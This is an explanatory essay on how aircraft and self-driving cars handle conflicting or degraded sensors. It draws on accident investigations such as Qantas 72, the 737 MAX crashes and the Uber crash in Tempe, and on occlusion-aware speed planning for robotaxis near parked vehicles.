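No rule for resolving sensor disagreements works in every case. Taking the middle value and rejecting outliers both depend on most sensors working. Permanent rejection adds another risk, because the system can exclude its only good sensor early in a flight and never use it again.

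Weighting sensor readings by their stated uncertainty, as a Kalman filter does, works very well if the stated errors are accurate, but it handles a real contradiction badly. If lidar and radar put one object at 38 m and 60 m, each with an error of 0.5 m, the weighted result is 49 m with an error of 0.35 m. Neither sensor detected anything at 49 m, yet the formula assigns that figure a smaller error than either reading because it uses only the stated errors and ignores the 22 m gap between the readings.

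Fusion can do worse than one good sensor when the software has the wrong error estimates. Suppose two unbiased, independent sensors each have a stated error of 1 m, so the software weights them equally, but the second sensor's real error is 10 m. The fused error is √(1² + 10²)/2, or about 5 m, which is five times the good sensor's error. With equal weights, adding the second sensor helps only if its real error is less than √3 (about 1.7) times that of the first. With correct weights, adding it can't increase the average error.

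Software can also keep both hypotheses, tracking a possible object at 38 m and another at 60 m until later readings favour one of them. But two possibilities in each of 20 frames give more than a million histories, so the software has to delete the unlikely ones and may delete the true one. The planner must also act in the meantime. It can look for an action that is acceptable under both hypotheses, which for a car often means braking gently.

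When sensors disagree, a system can act on the more dangerous hypothesis. This suits a slow car that might have a pedestrian ahead, since a needless stop usually does little harm. It fails when the response is itself dangerous. For example, an aircraft that lowers its nose to escape a stall that isn't happening may dive, as several have.

### Two frozen vanes and one that worked

In November 2008, workers at Perpignan in France rinsed an Airbus A320 without protecting its angle-of-attack vanes, and water got into at least two of the three. Three days later, on 27 November, the aircraft took off as XL Airways Germany flight 888T, a check flight before the airline returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. The Flight Safety Foundation, drawing on the official report, BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010), says the water froze at about 32,000 feet. Vanes 1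 and 2 stuck within about two minutes of each other, at nearly the same cruising angle.

The crew later slowed the aircraft to test the system that keeps an A320 from stalling. The computers should have intervened, but they could not because two vanes were still indicating a cruising angle. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, which showed that the third vane was working. The captain added full power and pushed the nose down, but the tailplane had automatically trimmed fully nose-up, and the pilots lost control. All seven people on board died 62 seconds after the first warning.

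The aircraft had enough other data to show that the readings from its two angle-of-attack vanes, frozen in cruising position, could not both be correct. According to BEA findings reproduced by Albright, a pilot who writes on aviation safety, the nose was 18.6° above the horizon when the warning sounded. The aircraft had lost about 30 feet in the previous seven seconds, so its path pointed only about 1.5° downwards. In still air, the angle of attack is the angle between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going, which here was about 20°.

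One cross-check of this kind did work. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that one system calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. A heavier aircraft needs a larger angle at the same speed, so vanes stuck at a small angle made the first weight too low. The disagreement triggered a message to check the weight, but nobody noticed it. A crew that did notice would still have had to work out that the vanes were at fault.

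The BEA attributed the loss of control to both the improvised test and the vanes. The crew began the test at about 4,000 feet, although the check programme called for about 14,000, and did not stop it when the aircraft reached the minimum speeds in their documents. Either a better rule for handling contradictory sensors or following the programme would have helped.

A second case shows outvoting more clearly. Germany's accident investigator, BFU (2015), examined an Airbus A321 that left Bilbao with 109 people on board on 5 November 2014. Angle-of-attack vanes 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5° during the climb. The maximum angle allowed by the stall protection falls as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. When that limit reached 4.2°, below the frozen reading, the computers responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall. Once the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the computers pushed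 the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at about 4,000 feet per minute.

About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the computers rejected the data unit connected to the third vane because its angle differed too much from the other two, although it was the only correct one. The captain levelled off at about 27,000 feet and then had to hold the stick more than halfway back for most of an hour.

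The computers had treated vane 3 as the faulty one, and the airline's technicians on the ground at first did the same. The aircraft's fault system listed a failure involving that vane, and the technicians suggested switching off its data unit if necessary, but this changed nothing. Sixteen minutes later they suggested that vanes 1 and 2 might have frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, the computers had too few sources left to run the stall protection, so they shut it down and the aircraft flew normally again. A later examination of the vanes found no damage or dirt that would explain the blockage, as one would expect if ice had melted.

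Airbus's emergency procedure for any repeat of the incident was to switch off two of the three units to prevent a vote among them. EASA, the European regulator, made the procedure mandatory within five weeks of the incident, and *AD 2015-0087* (2015) later covered replacing the vanes.

### Qantas flight 72

Seven weeks before the Perpignan accident, one of an Airbus A330's three data units malfunctioned and twice caused the aircraft to pitch nose-down over the Indian Ocean. *In-flight upset* (2011), by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, traces how the false data passed the filter. The aircraft, Qantas flight 72, was cruising at 37,000 feet on 7 October 2008 when unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes, probably because it was labelling the value of one quantity as another. The unit marked the false air data as valid.

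For most quantities, the A330's flight computers used the middle of the three units' values. They treated angle of attack differently because vanes 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the nose, so in a sideslip both can be wrong in the same way and outvote vane 1 on the left. This happened on a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, when the software rejected a correct reading from vane 1.

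Airbus then redesigned the rule so that the computers averaged vanes 1 and 2. If either moved too far from the middle value of all three, the computers held the last good figure for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected the unit that differed for the rest of the flight. After the 1.2 seconds, they took one fresh reading without making the comparison.

On Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, a faulty unit on an Airbus A330 sent false spikes in angle of attack to the flight computers. After a spike, the computers used the last valid value for 1.2 seconds. A single spike did no harm, but a short spike could cause a dive if a second was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. In Airbus's reconstruction, the computers averaged the true angle of 2.3° with a spike of 50.6° to get about 26°, and moved the elevators 10° to lower the nose. The aircraft did not respond to the captain's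 stick for about two seconds. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, many of them thrown against the ceiling.

The ordinary rule of taking the middle value would have ignored the spikes, because the middle value of 50.6°, 2.3° and 2.3° is 2.3°. A change meant to protect against two vanes failing together had made the system vulnerable to the failure of a single unit.

The backup computers could not protect the aircraft because they had the same design error. After the first dive, the computer in charge detected a fault and handed over control, but less than three minutes later another computer commanded a second dive. Each computer also had two channels that checked each other, with software written by separate teams. But both teams worked from the same specification, which contained the error, and counting the computers would not have revealed this common cause.

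Airbus had concluded in its safety assessment that false angles could cause such a dive only if two units gave wrong data at once, and had estimated that this would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The two frozen-vane cases happened on a different model, so they don't directly contradict that figure. But they show that multiplying failure rates can greatly underestimate the risk if the calculation ignores how water or frost could affect two vanes at once.

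The ATSB notes that the dive happened once in 28 million flight hours, which met the certification standard for an event of this severity. Airbus changed the software anyway. According to the ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011), wrong data from any single unit no longer affects the calculation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the use of one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, but MCAS, software that automatically lowered the nose at high angles of attack, used only one of them on any flight and did not compare it with the other. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, one vane read about 21° higher than the other because it was miscalibrated. MCAS used the higher reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew lost control.

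Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after its left angle-of-attack vane failed just after take-off. This crash and the earlier crash of Lion Air flight 610 killed 346 people in total. Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In* reports that the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken the vane, while the Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault. In either case, the right vane was giving a plausible angle.

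Comparing two sensors can reveal a contradiction but can't show which sensor is wrong. Detecting the contradiction would have been enough on the 737 MAX, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. Boeing's revised software compares the two angle-of-attack vanes, and MCAS does not activate if they differ by 5.5° or more. Switching off a function when its inputs disagree works well if the vehicle can do without that function. This rule alone is not enough for perception in a moving car, because the car can't drive without it.

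### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had radar, lidar and cameras, and its system recorded no sensor failure. It detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but repeatedly changed its classification of her. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

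| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, from lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the same two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
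| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The contradiction was only about what kind of object she was. The measurements agreed that something was there, and her successive positions showed her crossing the road towards the car's lane. But each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

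Keeping several hypotheses would have worked well here, because the car should brake whether the object moving into its lane is a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown. When the system first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 m away. It needed about 42 m to stop from 20 m/s within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the system could brake.

The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid a collision within those limits. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the human operator to step in. After the delay, the software still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that could prevent the collision. The car hit her at 39 mph (17 m/s). If it had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the system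 recognised the danger, it would have hit her at about 18 mph (8 m/s), with roughly a fifth of the energy.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its system was driving, which removed an independent check. After the crash, Uber made both available again and changed its own system to keep an object's track history when the object was reclassified and to brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision.

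### The argument for cameras alone

Contradictions like these are one reason Tesla gives for relying on cameras. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's argument that because "Humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets", cameras and artificial neural networks should be able to drive too. Musk concludes that they are the only route to a general solution.

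Human drivers prove that light reaching a single point carries enough information for ordinary driving, and a car's cameras look in every direction without getting tired. But this doesn't show that vision is the only way to drive. The argument also takes human performance as the standard, and people drive badly in fog and low sun. Drivers can also squint, lean to one side or lower a sun visor, which a camera fixed behind the windscreen can't do.

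Musk's second premise is that additional sensors introduce their own errors. He says that Tesla's vision became so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. In 2025 he said that disagreement between sensors, which he called "sensor contention", makes cars less safe. The equal-weights example above shows that this can happen. Radar with poor vertical resolution can report a bridge as a stationary object at road level, and if the software gives that reading too much weight, the car brakes unnecessarily.

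When a camera and radar disagree, the harm comes from giving one of them the wrong weight, which engineers can correct. Removing the radar ends the disagreement but leaves the camera's own errors in place and makes them harder to detect. If glare hides a truck from the camera but radar still detects it, the disagreement alerts the system to a possible error that the camera alone would not reveal. Overlapping cameras can check one another to some extent, but the same fog affects them all.

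Tesla's history with needless braking is inconclusive about whether removing a conflicting sensor helps. Some of the company's data linked the problem to the removal of radar in 2021, so removing a source of conflict did not fix it. But reports had almost stopped by 2026 even though radar had not returned, which suggests that immature software was a larger cause than the choice of sensors.

The third premise is that effort is better spent on vision than on sensor fusion. Musk argued this in 2021 on the grounds that vision is much more precise than radar. Every additional type of sensor needs calibration, cleaning, training data and engineers. Cameras are cheap enough to put on millions of cars, which record rare situations that a small fleet might never encounter.

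The fog simulations by Panwar and colleagues support this premise more than Tesla's critics usually admit, because training in fog recovered nearly all the performance the camera detector had lost. A company that adds a sensor before training its cameras properly might be paying for information it already has. But some of the loss remained in the densest fog, and training can't recover a traffic light from saturated pixels.

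### The argument for different kinds of sensor

Diversity, the use of sensors that work on different physical principles, is meant to lower the beta factor. Suppose that in some kind of fog a camera and a radar each miss 20% of vehicles. If their misses are independent, both sensors will miss the same vehicle only 4% of the time. A second camera in place of the radar might barely help, because it would miss nearly the same vehicles as the first.

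The benefit of using two sensors depends on how the software combines them. If each sensor also gives a false alarm in 1% of frames, a car that brakes when either one detects something has false alarms in about 2% of frames. A car that brakes only when both agree cuts false alarms to 0.01%, but it misses 36% of vehicles, far more than either sensor alone. A fusion system built to suppress false braking can therefore miss more vehicles in fog than a single camera.

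Waymo argues that its cameras, radar and lidar complement one another, especially in bad weather. It also says its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and lowers speed and eases braking when it detects poor grip. By October 2025 the company had over 100 million driverless miles behind its current design but only tens of thousands of miles in snow. Waymo's account does not compare the system with a camera-only version, so it gives reasons for the design but no test of it.

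Beigi and Park collect earlier experiments in which fusion did better than single sensors. In one, a network that combined lidar and camera data scored 96% at finding the road surface. The experiment used KITTI, a set of German driving recordings made in daylight and good weather, so it shows that two working sensors are better than one but provides little evidence about what happens when one fails. Beigi and Park also recommend adding thermal cameras, which detect body heat and would provide a sensor that works on another physical principle.

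Weather experiments support using different types of sensors, but the support is uneven. Radar detected a car in all the weather conditions that Sezgin and colleagues created in a test chamber, so it might have helped in the Tesla crashes NHTSA is investigating. But a normal lidar would have missed most vehicle echoes in the densest fog that Ikeda and colleagues recorded, so Jalopnik's claim that low visibility has little effect on lidar is too strong.

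The failures of different sensors are not fully independent. The downpour that Smith and colleagues recorded at Cardington affected radar, lidar and camera alike. Radar should get most of the weight in fog, but much less in a downpour.

Losing a sensor completely can also impair a fusion network. A network trained only on complete data may depend heavily on lidar for distance, and blank lidar input is unlike anything in its training data. It may then detect objects less reliably than a network trained on cameras alone. Engineers reduce this problem by randomly removing one sensor's data during training, so that the network learns to work with the remaining sensors.

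Cameras alone may well be sensible for driver assistance in good weather, since the driver is supposed to catch errors and cost matters a great deal. The case for combining different types of sensors is much stronger for driverless cars, where nobody on board is watching for failures that trigger no warning.

### A comparison that would settle the dispute

Crash rates for Tesla and Waymo can't show whether cameras alone work as well as cameras combined with other sensors, because the companies also differ in software, maps, streets and human supervision. A fair test would put every sensor on the same cars and record the same drives in fog, low sun, rain, snow and darkness. One team would build the best system it could from the camera data, and another would do the same from all the data, with the same budget and computing power. Neither team would see the test drives in advance.

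The test would need an independent record of where people and vehicles were, for example from survey-grade positioning equipment they carried. For each condition, the judges would count how many objects each system missed at the distance where the car still had room to stop, how many of those misses it did not flag as doubtful, and how often it braked needlessly. They would repeat the count with a dirty lens, a misaligned radar and a disconnected lidar. Averaging the scores over all weather would obscure any difference between the systems, since most driving takes place in conditions both handle well.

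Such a test would have to be large, because even a system that missed no pedestrians would need about 3,000 independent encounters in one condition to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. If the system with all sensors missed clearly fewer pedestrians in fog and glare at the same rate of needless braking, the second premise of the argument for using only cameras would be false. But Musk would be right that effort should go into improving the camera system if that advantage disappeared once the camera system had been trained on enough bad-weather data.

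## How fast to go when part of the scene is hidden

However well a car combines its sensors, there is a distance beyond which it cannot rely on them. It therefore has to choose a speed that suits that distance. The basic rule is that the car must be able to stop within the distance it knows to be clear:

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

A car moving at speed v covers a distance vt during the reaction time t, before the brakes take hold, and another v²/(2a) while braking at rate a. The total must not exceed the clear distance d, so the highest safe speed is √(a²t² + 2ad) − at.

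With a clear distance of 60 m, a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 5 m/s², the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is about 80 km/h. If a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², that speed drops to about 63 km/h. A car that drives at 80 km/h because its software has not detected the wet road needs 93 m to stop, and is still moving at 50 km/h at the end of the 60 m.

Errors in the clear distance, d, are just as serious. For example, a system might put d at 60 m but reliably detect a pedestrian in dark clothes only at 35 m.

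| | Dry road, 5 m/s² | Wet road, 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Highest speed for 60 m | 80 km/h | 63 km/h |
| Highest speed for 35 m | 59 km/h | 47 km/h |
| Speed on hitting a pedestrian first detected at 35 m, after driving at the speed for 60 m | 57 km/h | 44 km/h |

On the dry road, the car travels 11 m before the brakes take hold, leaving only 24 m for braking. That is 25 m too short, and because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of its stopping distance, it is still moving at 57 km/h when it collides.

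Therefore, d should be the distance at which the system reliably detects the relevant object that is hardest to detect. In the thickest fog, where lidar range can fall below 20 m, the rule limits a car that depends on lidar to about 40 km/h.

### People behind parked vehicles

A road can be clear for 60 m ahead while a pedestrian is hidden behind a van parked 10 m away. Engineers call this occlusion. The clear distance along the lane is then a poor guide to the safe speed, which depends on how long the pedestrian takes to reach the car's path after coming into view.

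Call that time T. If the car is farther away than its stopping distance when the pedestrian appears, it can stop. If it is closer than vT, its front will have passed before the pedestrian gets there. One of these is always true if vt + v²/(2a) is no more than vT, which simplifies to

v ≤ 2a(T − t).

Suppose the pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s and comes into view 1.5 m from the car's path, so T is 1 s. With the dry-road figures, the limit is 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. If the car moves over by 0.75 m, T rises to 1.5 s and the limit doubles to 36 km/h, so moving over can be as effective as slowing down. But a child running at 3 m/s covers the original 1.5 m in half a second, which is the car's full reaction time, so a collision can't be ruled out at any speed above zero.

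*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions in 2023 and 2024 between Waymo cars and road users hidden by other vehicles. Two happened in San Francisco, where a city bus hid a car in one and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in the other. In the third, in Phoenix, a stopped SUV hid a car turning left. The injuries were minor.

A more recent case shows how much it matters how fast a car is going before a hazard appears. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA (2026), the crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child had minor injuries. Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected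 the child as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In Waymo's computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) describes this comparison as "not that simple".

If the figures are right, the car's quick reaction removed more than four fifths of the energy that the human driver's car would have had on impact. But the comparison apparently starts both drivers at the same speed, so it does not show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed there. Braking at a given rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here about 17² − 6², or 253. A car that began to brake at the same point from just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching her. The published speeds are rounded, and a slower car would have arrived at a slightly different moment, but driving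 about 1 mph slower might have prevented the collision.

Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether they keep to posted speed limits.

### Planning for road users who may not exist

To slow down before a hazard appears, a planner needs a model of what the hidden space might contain. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, proposed an early method that assumes a vehicle could be anywhere the sensors cannot see. The software calculates everywhere such a vehicle could reach in the next few seconds, within the limits of physics and traffic law, and accepts a plan only if the autonomous car could still stop safely. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency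 Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls these imagined road users phantom vehicles.

The method is less restrictive when it uses earlier observations. Suppose the sensors showed that a side road was empty for 60 m just before a bus blocked the view. If hidden vehicles can travel at most 14 m/s, none can be closer than 46 m one second after that observation.

Nyberg and colleagues extend this check with a planner that considers only plans that leave the car a safe way out if somebody emerges, then chooses the one that works best if nobody does. They tested it in a simulation of a car approaching the crest of a hill at about 14 m/s, where the visible distance shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. With the reaction time of 0.2 s and braking of 5 m/s² they used, the stopping rule allows about 11 m/s when the visible distance is 15 m.

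A planner that ignored hidden space kept its speed and could not stop for a stationary car beyond the crest. With a simple safety check added, it drove normally for two seconds and then braked as hard as it could, whether or not a car was there. If the road was empty, it accelerated sharply until the check stopped it again. The full planner slowed down early, needed no emergency braking and could still stop for the hidden car. Slowing early also gives following drivers a gentle change of speed instead of an emergency stop for no visible reason.

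The safety guarantee assumes that the car detects everything in its line of sight, and this assumption fails when perception is degraded. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating a margin of the visible area as hidden too. A car with degraded sensors would have to go further and treat as hidden every place where it could not reliably detect a pedestrian.

The method also needs an assumed maximum speed for hidden road users. Suppose a car waits at a junction where a building blocks the view to the left, and it needs three seconds to cross the lane. If hidden vehicles travel at no more than 50 km/h, the car needs a clear view of 42 m. If the maximum is 100 km/h, it needs 83 m. Without a maximum, the car would never cross, because a fast enough vehicle could always arrive from beyond its view.

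### What a car may reasonably assume

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, tried to define which assumptions are fair. All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and they called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas, beginning with the gap to the car in front:

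gap = vt + ½gt² + (v + gt)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

The formula assumes that the following car, travelling at speed v, accelerates at up to g during its reaction time t and then brakes at b or harder. It also assumes that the car in front, travelling at speed u, brakes no harder than B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. If the car in front is stationary and g is zero, the formula becomes the stopping-distance rule.

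With both cars at 30 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 s, and g, b and B set to 2, 5 and 8 m/s², the gap is 55 m. If the following car had to allow for the car in front stopping instantly, the last term would be zero and the gap would double to 111 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that traffic could not flow normally if cars had to keep that distance, and that regulators should set the acceleration and braking limits.

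RSS requires a car to allow for a road user in any hidden place, moving at any speed, unless this leads to an "unreasonable situation". The car may therefore assume that a hidden road user is not exceeding a maximum speed for that place, which depends partly on who has priority. It may also ignore situations that could arise only if somebody had already broken the rules. On a motorway, for example, it need not allow for a stationary car hidden just in front of the car it is following, because the driver ahead should have kept a safe distance from the stationary car.

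Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if every road user follows these rules. But the rules let a car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not step out, and a child in Santa Monica did. RSS is therefore better at assigning responsibility for a crash than at preventing one caused by someone who breaks the rules, as children often do. Its limits can vary by location, so a car could count on much less caution from pedestrians near a school, but the protection then depends on whoever sets the limits.

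The engineering association IEEE turned the idea into a standard, IEEE 2846, in 2022. It lists the minimum assumptions about other people's reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must build into their safety models. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) uses the example of a pedestrian beside the road to contrast allowing for a sudden sideways jump with relying on what experience makes foreseeable.

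The standard leaves the numbers to developers, so two cars could both comply and still pass the same parked van at very different speeds. IEEE (2024) published a companion guide, IEEE 3321, on choosing those numbers, checking them and updating them as a scene changes. IEEE notes that following the guide does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. It amended the standard in 2025.

### Weighing the chances

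A planner can also estimate how likely somebody is to emerge from the hidden area, and accept a small risk. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, argue that zero risk may be impossible to achieve, since a car might have to stand still until it could see everything. Their controller simulates many possible futures and adjusts the car's speed to keep the chance of a collision below a chosen limit.

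In simulator tests, pedestrians stepped out from behind a parked truck at random times. In one set of 50 trials, the car started 180 m away with the limit at 10%. It avoided a collision in 98% of the trials and took 26.9 seconds on average. A controller that braked whenever it detected any risk avoided all collisions but took 55.5 seconds.

The time saved is large, but the safety figures differ by a single crash. With no crashes in 50 trials, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 6%. A controller that held a steady speed also had no collisions from this starting point, although it crashed in 26% of trials when the car started closer and faster. A 10% limit would be far too high on real roads, where a car may pass dozens of parked trucks in a day.

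*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds harder tests by adding hidden road users to recorded traffic. In the tests below, the search found no manoeuvre that would let a reference car avoid the hazard once it came into view, but found one that would work if the car could see the hazard earlier. The distances are medians for the same scenes without the hazard.

| Planner | Hit the pedestrian (61 tests) | Distance in 4 s | Hit the vehicle (31 tests) | Distance in 4 s |
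|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to visible traffic | 100% | 40.9 m | 100% | 62.7 m |
| Drives more slowly throughout | 11.6% | 23.9 m | 11.1% | 36.7 m |
| Allows for hidden road users | 23.7% | 17.1 m | 16.0% | 49.3 m |

The 100% figures are expected, because the reference car used the same kind of planner. Comparing the other two is more useful and shows that a sophisticated planner is not always better than a lower speed. With hidden pedestrians, driving slowly led to fewer collisions and less delay than allowing for hidden road users. With hidden vehicles, the planner that allowed for them covered a third more distance but had a few more collisions.

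Both slower planners look better in the table than they should. With pedestrians, Ma and colleagues counted only 6.1% of the slow planner's runs and 9.9% of the other's as successes, because a run fails if the car arrives late or breaks another safety condition. The car may have avoided some collisions only because it got there after the pedestrian had crossed.

Driving models can also learn to slow down early. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained such models on simulated pedestrians who appeared 1.1 to 2 seconds before a possible collision. For one model, ReCogDrive, the share of test scenes without a predicted collision rose from 39% to 77%. Most of the improvement came from slowing down before reaching a parked vehicle, and there was little improvement in braking after the pedestrian came into view.

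On a real car, the share of safe passes rose from one in five to four in five, though chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. When Luo and colleagues left out the training scenes in which nobody emerged, the model learned to brake indiscriminately. This raised its simulated score to 94% and would have ranked it first in a test that counts only collisions.

### The case against slowing down

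Slowing down also has risks, especially in fog, where a car may be hit from behind. Suppose a human driver approaches from behind at 90 km/h, can see 50 m ahead, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². If the car in front is doing 50 km/h, the driver avoids it with about 20 m to spare. If it is doing 30 km/h, the driver hits it with a speed difference of about 19 km/h. If it has stopped in the lane, the driver hits it at about 80 km/h.

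Crash evidence supports this concern. In December 1990, 99 vehicles collided in fog on Interstate 75 near Calhoun, Tennessee, and 12 people died. The NTSB blamed drivers for responding to the sudden loss of visibility by travelling at very different speeds. The danger seems smaller in clear weather, since none of the reported cases of needless braking by Teslas involved a crash.

The risk of being hit from behind is a good reason to slow gradually and early enough for others to adapt, but it doesn't justify driving faster than the sensors allow. A car that keeps its speed in fog may run into stopped traffic. At Calhoun, the drivers who hit others could not stop within the distance they could see. If the safe speed is so low that the car becomes an obstacle, it may be better to leave the road, which the next section covers.

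Another objection to the stopping rule is that people break it all the time, mostly without harm. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car at 30 m/s, which needs 45 m to stop even if it brakes at 10 m/s² with no reaction time. Drivers often follow more closely than that, although the car in front could be hiding a stationary one. At night, many also drive too fast to stop within the distance their dipped headlights light up.

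Drivers who go too fast to stop within the range of their headlights usually avoid a crash because there is rarely an obstacle beyond that range. But about three quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark, when far fewer people are walking. Alcohol and fast roads explain part of this, so the figure does not measure how many people die because of this habit, but it suggests that the habit is more dangerous than it feels. A fleet also meets rare events much more often than one driver does. If a pedestrian steps out unseen once every million kilometres, most drivers will never experience it, but a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 300 km a day, will meet such a pedestrian nearly once a day on average.

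The most common drawback of caution is delay, both for passengers and for everyone stuck behind them. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h for 50 m beside a parked van takes an extra 2.4 seconds. If somebody steps out on one pass in 100,000, this adds up to 67 hours of delay for each time the lower speed matters. If somebody steps out on one pass in 1,000, as might happen outside a school in the morning, the total is 40 minutes. The same caution can therefore be excessive on one street and clearly worthwhile on another, which is the best argument for weighing probabilities, provided the estimates are good.

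### The same rule in the air

An aircraft that relies on seeing other traffic has to detect it far enough away to turn or climb in time. The required distance is the closing speed multiplied by the response time. The FAA's usual figure for a pilot's response is 12.5 seconds, including five to recognise the collision course. The pilots of two light aircraft closing at 120 m/s therefore need to see each other's aircraft from 1.5 km away, where a 10 m wingspan looks narrower than the full moon.

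Slowing down helps much less in the air than it does on a road. If a drone flying at 20 m/s meets a light aircraft head-on at 60 m/s, the drone must detect it 1 km away to have 12.5 seconds to respond. A hovering drone would still need to detect it 750 m away, because the other aircraft keeps coming.

Clouds hide aircraft much as parked vans hide pedestrians. International rules for visual flight generally require pilots to stay at least 1,500 m horizontally from cloud, so that they have time to react if another aircraft comes out of it. Two light aircraft meeting head-on at that distance have 12.5 seconds before they collide. If the aircraft coming out of the cloud is instead a business jet at 250 knots, they have about eight seconds.

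## When a road vehicle should slow, pull over or stop

Slowing down gives a car more time to react, but it doesn't help if the road ahead is flooded or a camera has failed. The car then has to pull over or stop, or its operator has to keep it from setting out. Each of these responses depends on some working perception or on a forecast used in its place.

| Response | What the car still has to perceive | Main danger |
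|---|---|---|
| Continue with limits, such as no motorways | Nearly everything, in a narrower set of conditions | The limits don't match the real weakness |
| Slow down | The lane, and everything within the shorter stopping distance | A rear-end collision |
| Leave at the next exit | Its lane, its position and the traffic alongside, perhaps for minutes | Perception gets worse on the way |
| Pull over | The traffic alongside and a long stretch of shoulder | Hitting someone on the shoulder |
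| Stop in the lane | The road within stopping distance, and very little afterwards | A rear-end collision or a blocked road |
| Withdraw the fleet before bad weather | Nothing, if the forecast is good | Lost service for a storm that never comes |

Pulling over requires much more from the sensors than stopping in the lane does. Suppose a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) takes four seconds to move onto the shoulder and then brakes at 3 m/s². It covers 100 m while moving sideways and another 104 m while braking, so it needs about 200 m of shoulder clear of parked vehicles and people. If it can reliably detect a person only within 50 m, it must first slow to about 57 km/h in its lane. A car with mud on its right-hand sensors may still be able to stop safely in its lane, but it should not pull over to the right.

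The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry document, recommends parking outside the traffic lanes where possible. It also lists cases where stopping in the lane may be the best or only option, including a sudden white-out, a flooded road, a large-scale conflict between sensors, and the loss of several sensors at once, for instance in a swarm of insects. The consortium wants cars to be able to make a controlled stop at any moment, even halfway through another fallback. The document does not specify when a car should give up trying to park, which is a hard decision when the car is in dense traffic and running on its backup battery.

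### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

After a failure, a fail-safe system stops performing its function and enters a state in which it does no harm. In train brakes, for example, air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes released, so a burst pipe makes the train stop. A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, perhaps with reduced performance, at least until it reaches a safe state.

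Stopping in the lane is close to fail-safe, but a moving car can't simply shut down. From 25 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² takes about eight seconds. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that braked in a straight line would end up nearly 11 m outside the curve. Even the simplest stop needs steering, brakes and some knowledge of the lane for several seconds. Driving to an exit 3 km away at 25 m/s takes two minutes, and the car has to keep detecting other traffic the whole time.

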